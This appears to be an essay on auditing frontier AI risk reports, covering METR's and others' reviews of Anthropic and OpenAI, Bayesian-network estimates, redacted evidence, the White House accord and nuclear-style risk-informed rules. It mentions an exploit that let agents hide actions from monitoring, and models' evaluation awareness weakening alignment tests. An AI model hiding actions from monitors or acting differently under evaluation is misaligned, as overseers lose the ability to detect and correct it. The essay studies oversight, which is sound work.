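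Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

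The reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 30% probability of being capable and, if capable, a 1% probability of a dangerous disposition. An auditor thinks the probabilities are 3% and 10%. With the other numbers of the illustrative network, both arrive at the same risk:

Developer: 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06%
Auditor: 0.03 × 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06%

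If the next model is certainly capable, the developer's estimate rises to 0.2% and the auditor's to 2%. METR's reason is closer to the auditor's, so its agreement about the July 2026 models is little reassurance about more capable ones.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. So they could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion, but not whether the report described that evidence correctly. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

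The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An estimate of the oversight node from the public report would have been too optimistic. A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing how monitors fail could help people or models evade them. But withholding failures more often than successes biases the published record, whatever the motive.

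In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development, but found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, and the company had counted a missing answer as a negative answer in its summary. A reader who sees only the totals can't find this kind of error. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

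METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In a network, the survey would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the later evidence would account for most of the update.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. For the review, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR questioned the strength of some of the reasoning and raised the concern that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment tests.

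### When the auditor knows more than it can publish

Giving evaluators greater access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

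In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and could say what kind of evidence was missing. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR says the report therefore does not make its evidence transparent, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so another auditor might have reached a different conclusion from it. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints METR's statement in German.

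A network would let an auditor keep evidence secret but publish its likelihood ratio. Suppose an auditor judges that some redacted monitoring records are twice as probable if oversight would fail as they are if it would work. A reader who started with a 40% probability of failure could raise it to 57%, and a reader with a different prior could apply the same ratio. The public would still have to trust the auditor's ratio, but could see how much the secret evidence had changed the answer. A second auditor with the same access could check the ratio.

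### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's preferred name for AI). They agreed to four layers of control: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. He also described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

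The auditors are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should also prevent models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.

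In a network for loss of control, such an audit would mainly provide evidence about oversight. The accord does not require the auditor to estimate a probability of loss of control or compare one with a tolerance. Controls can also work as intended and still be too weak. For example, a monitor that reviews an agent's session after it ends may catch an attack too late.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, details the companies have yet to settle. Two companies could therefore pass audits that used very different tests, and an analyst could not give both results the same likelihood ratio.

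CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic will give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors, but not to user data, legal material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto publication and can ask for redactions only in categories defined in advance. These terms are better for auditing than those of the October review, but the excluded material might include evidence that affects the risk estimate.

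The size of the team may be a tighter limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread. A network could help the team choose what to read by showing which entries could change a decision if they were wrong and which hardly affect the result.

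### Using a network without letting it decide

Nuclear regulators have long used calculated probabilities without basing decisions on them alone. In its 1995 policy statement on probabilistic risk assessment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called for wider use of such calculations where this "complements the NRC's deterministic approach", meaning its fixed engineering requirements. A 1999 Commission paper distinguishes "risk-informed" decisions, which consider calculated risk together with other factors, from "risk-based" decisions, which rely only on calculated risk. The Commission endorsed risk-informed decisions and rejected risk-based ones, citing doubts about the completeness and quality of the calculations.

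The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies this to proposed changes at a nuclear plant. NRC staff will normally consider a change that raises the frequency of core damage by less than 1 in a million per year. They will consider an increase of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 only if the plant's total frequency can reasonably be expected to stay below 1 in 10,000, the same figure as the surrogate limit. They normally won't consider a larger increase. For approval, the plant must also comply with existing rules or obtain an exemption, keep several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change.

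An AI developer could combine fixed rules with a network in the same way. The rules might require that two people approve any access to a model's weights, and that testing stop after a serious security alert until someone outside the team agrees to restart it. The company would follow these rules however low the network's risk estimate was. It would use the network to set thresholds, compare safeguards and decide which test to run next.

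The company could hold back a release if either the combined rule or the network's estimate required it. This would limit the damage if the company chose a conveniently low prior. If the correct prior is 50% and the company uses 1%, adding the combined rule cuts the average cost of the mistake from $23 million to $3.1 million, because the company can no longer release a capable model with weak monitoring just by lowering the prior. If 1% is correct, the extra caution costs $2.2 million.

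This arrangement also makes auditing easier, because no change to the network can release a model that the rule blocks. To confirm the minimum level of protection, the auditor only has to check the rule and the three test results. Checking the network is still worthwhile because it may reveal a danger that the rule misses, such as one hidden by a false negative on the capability test.
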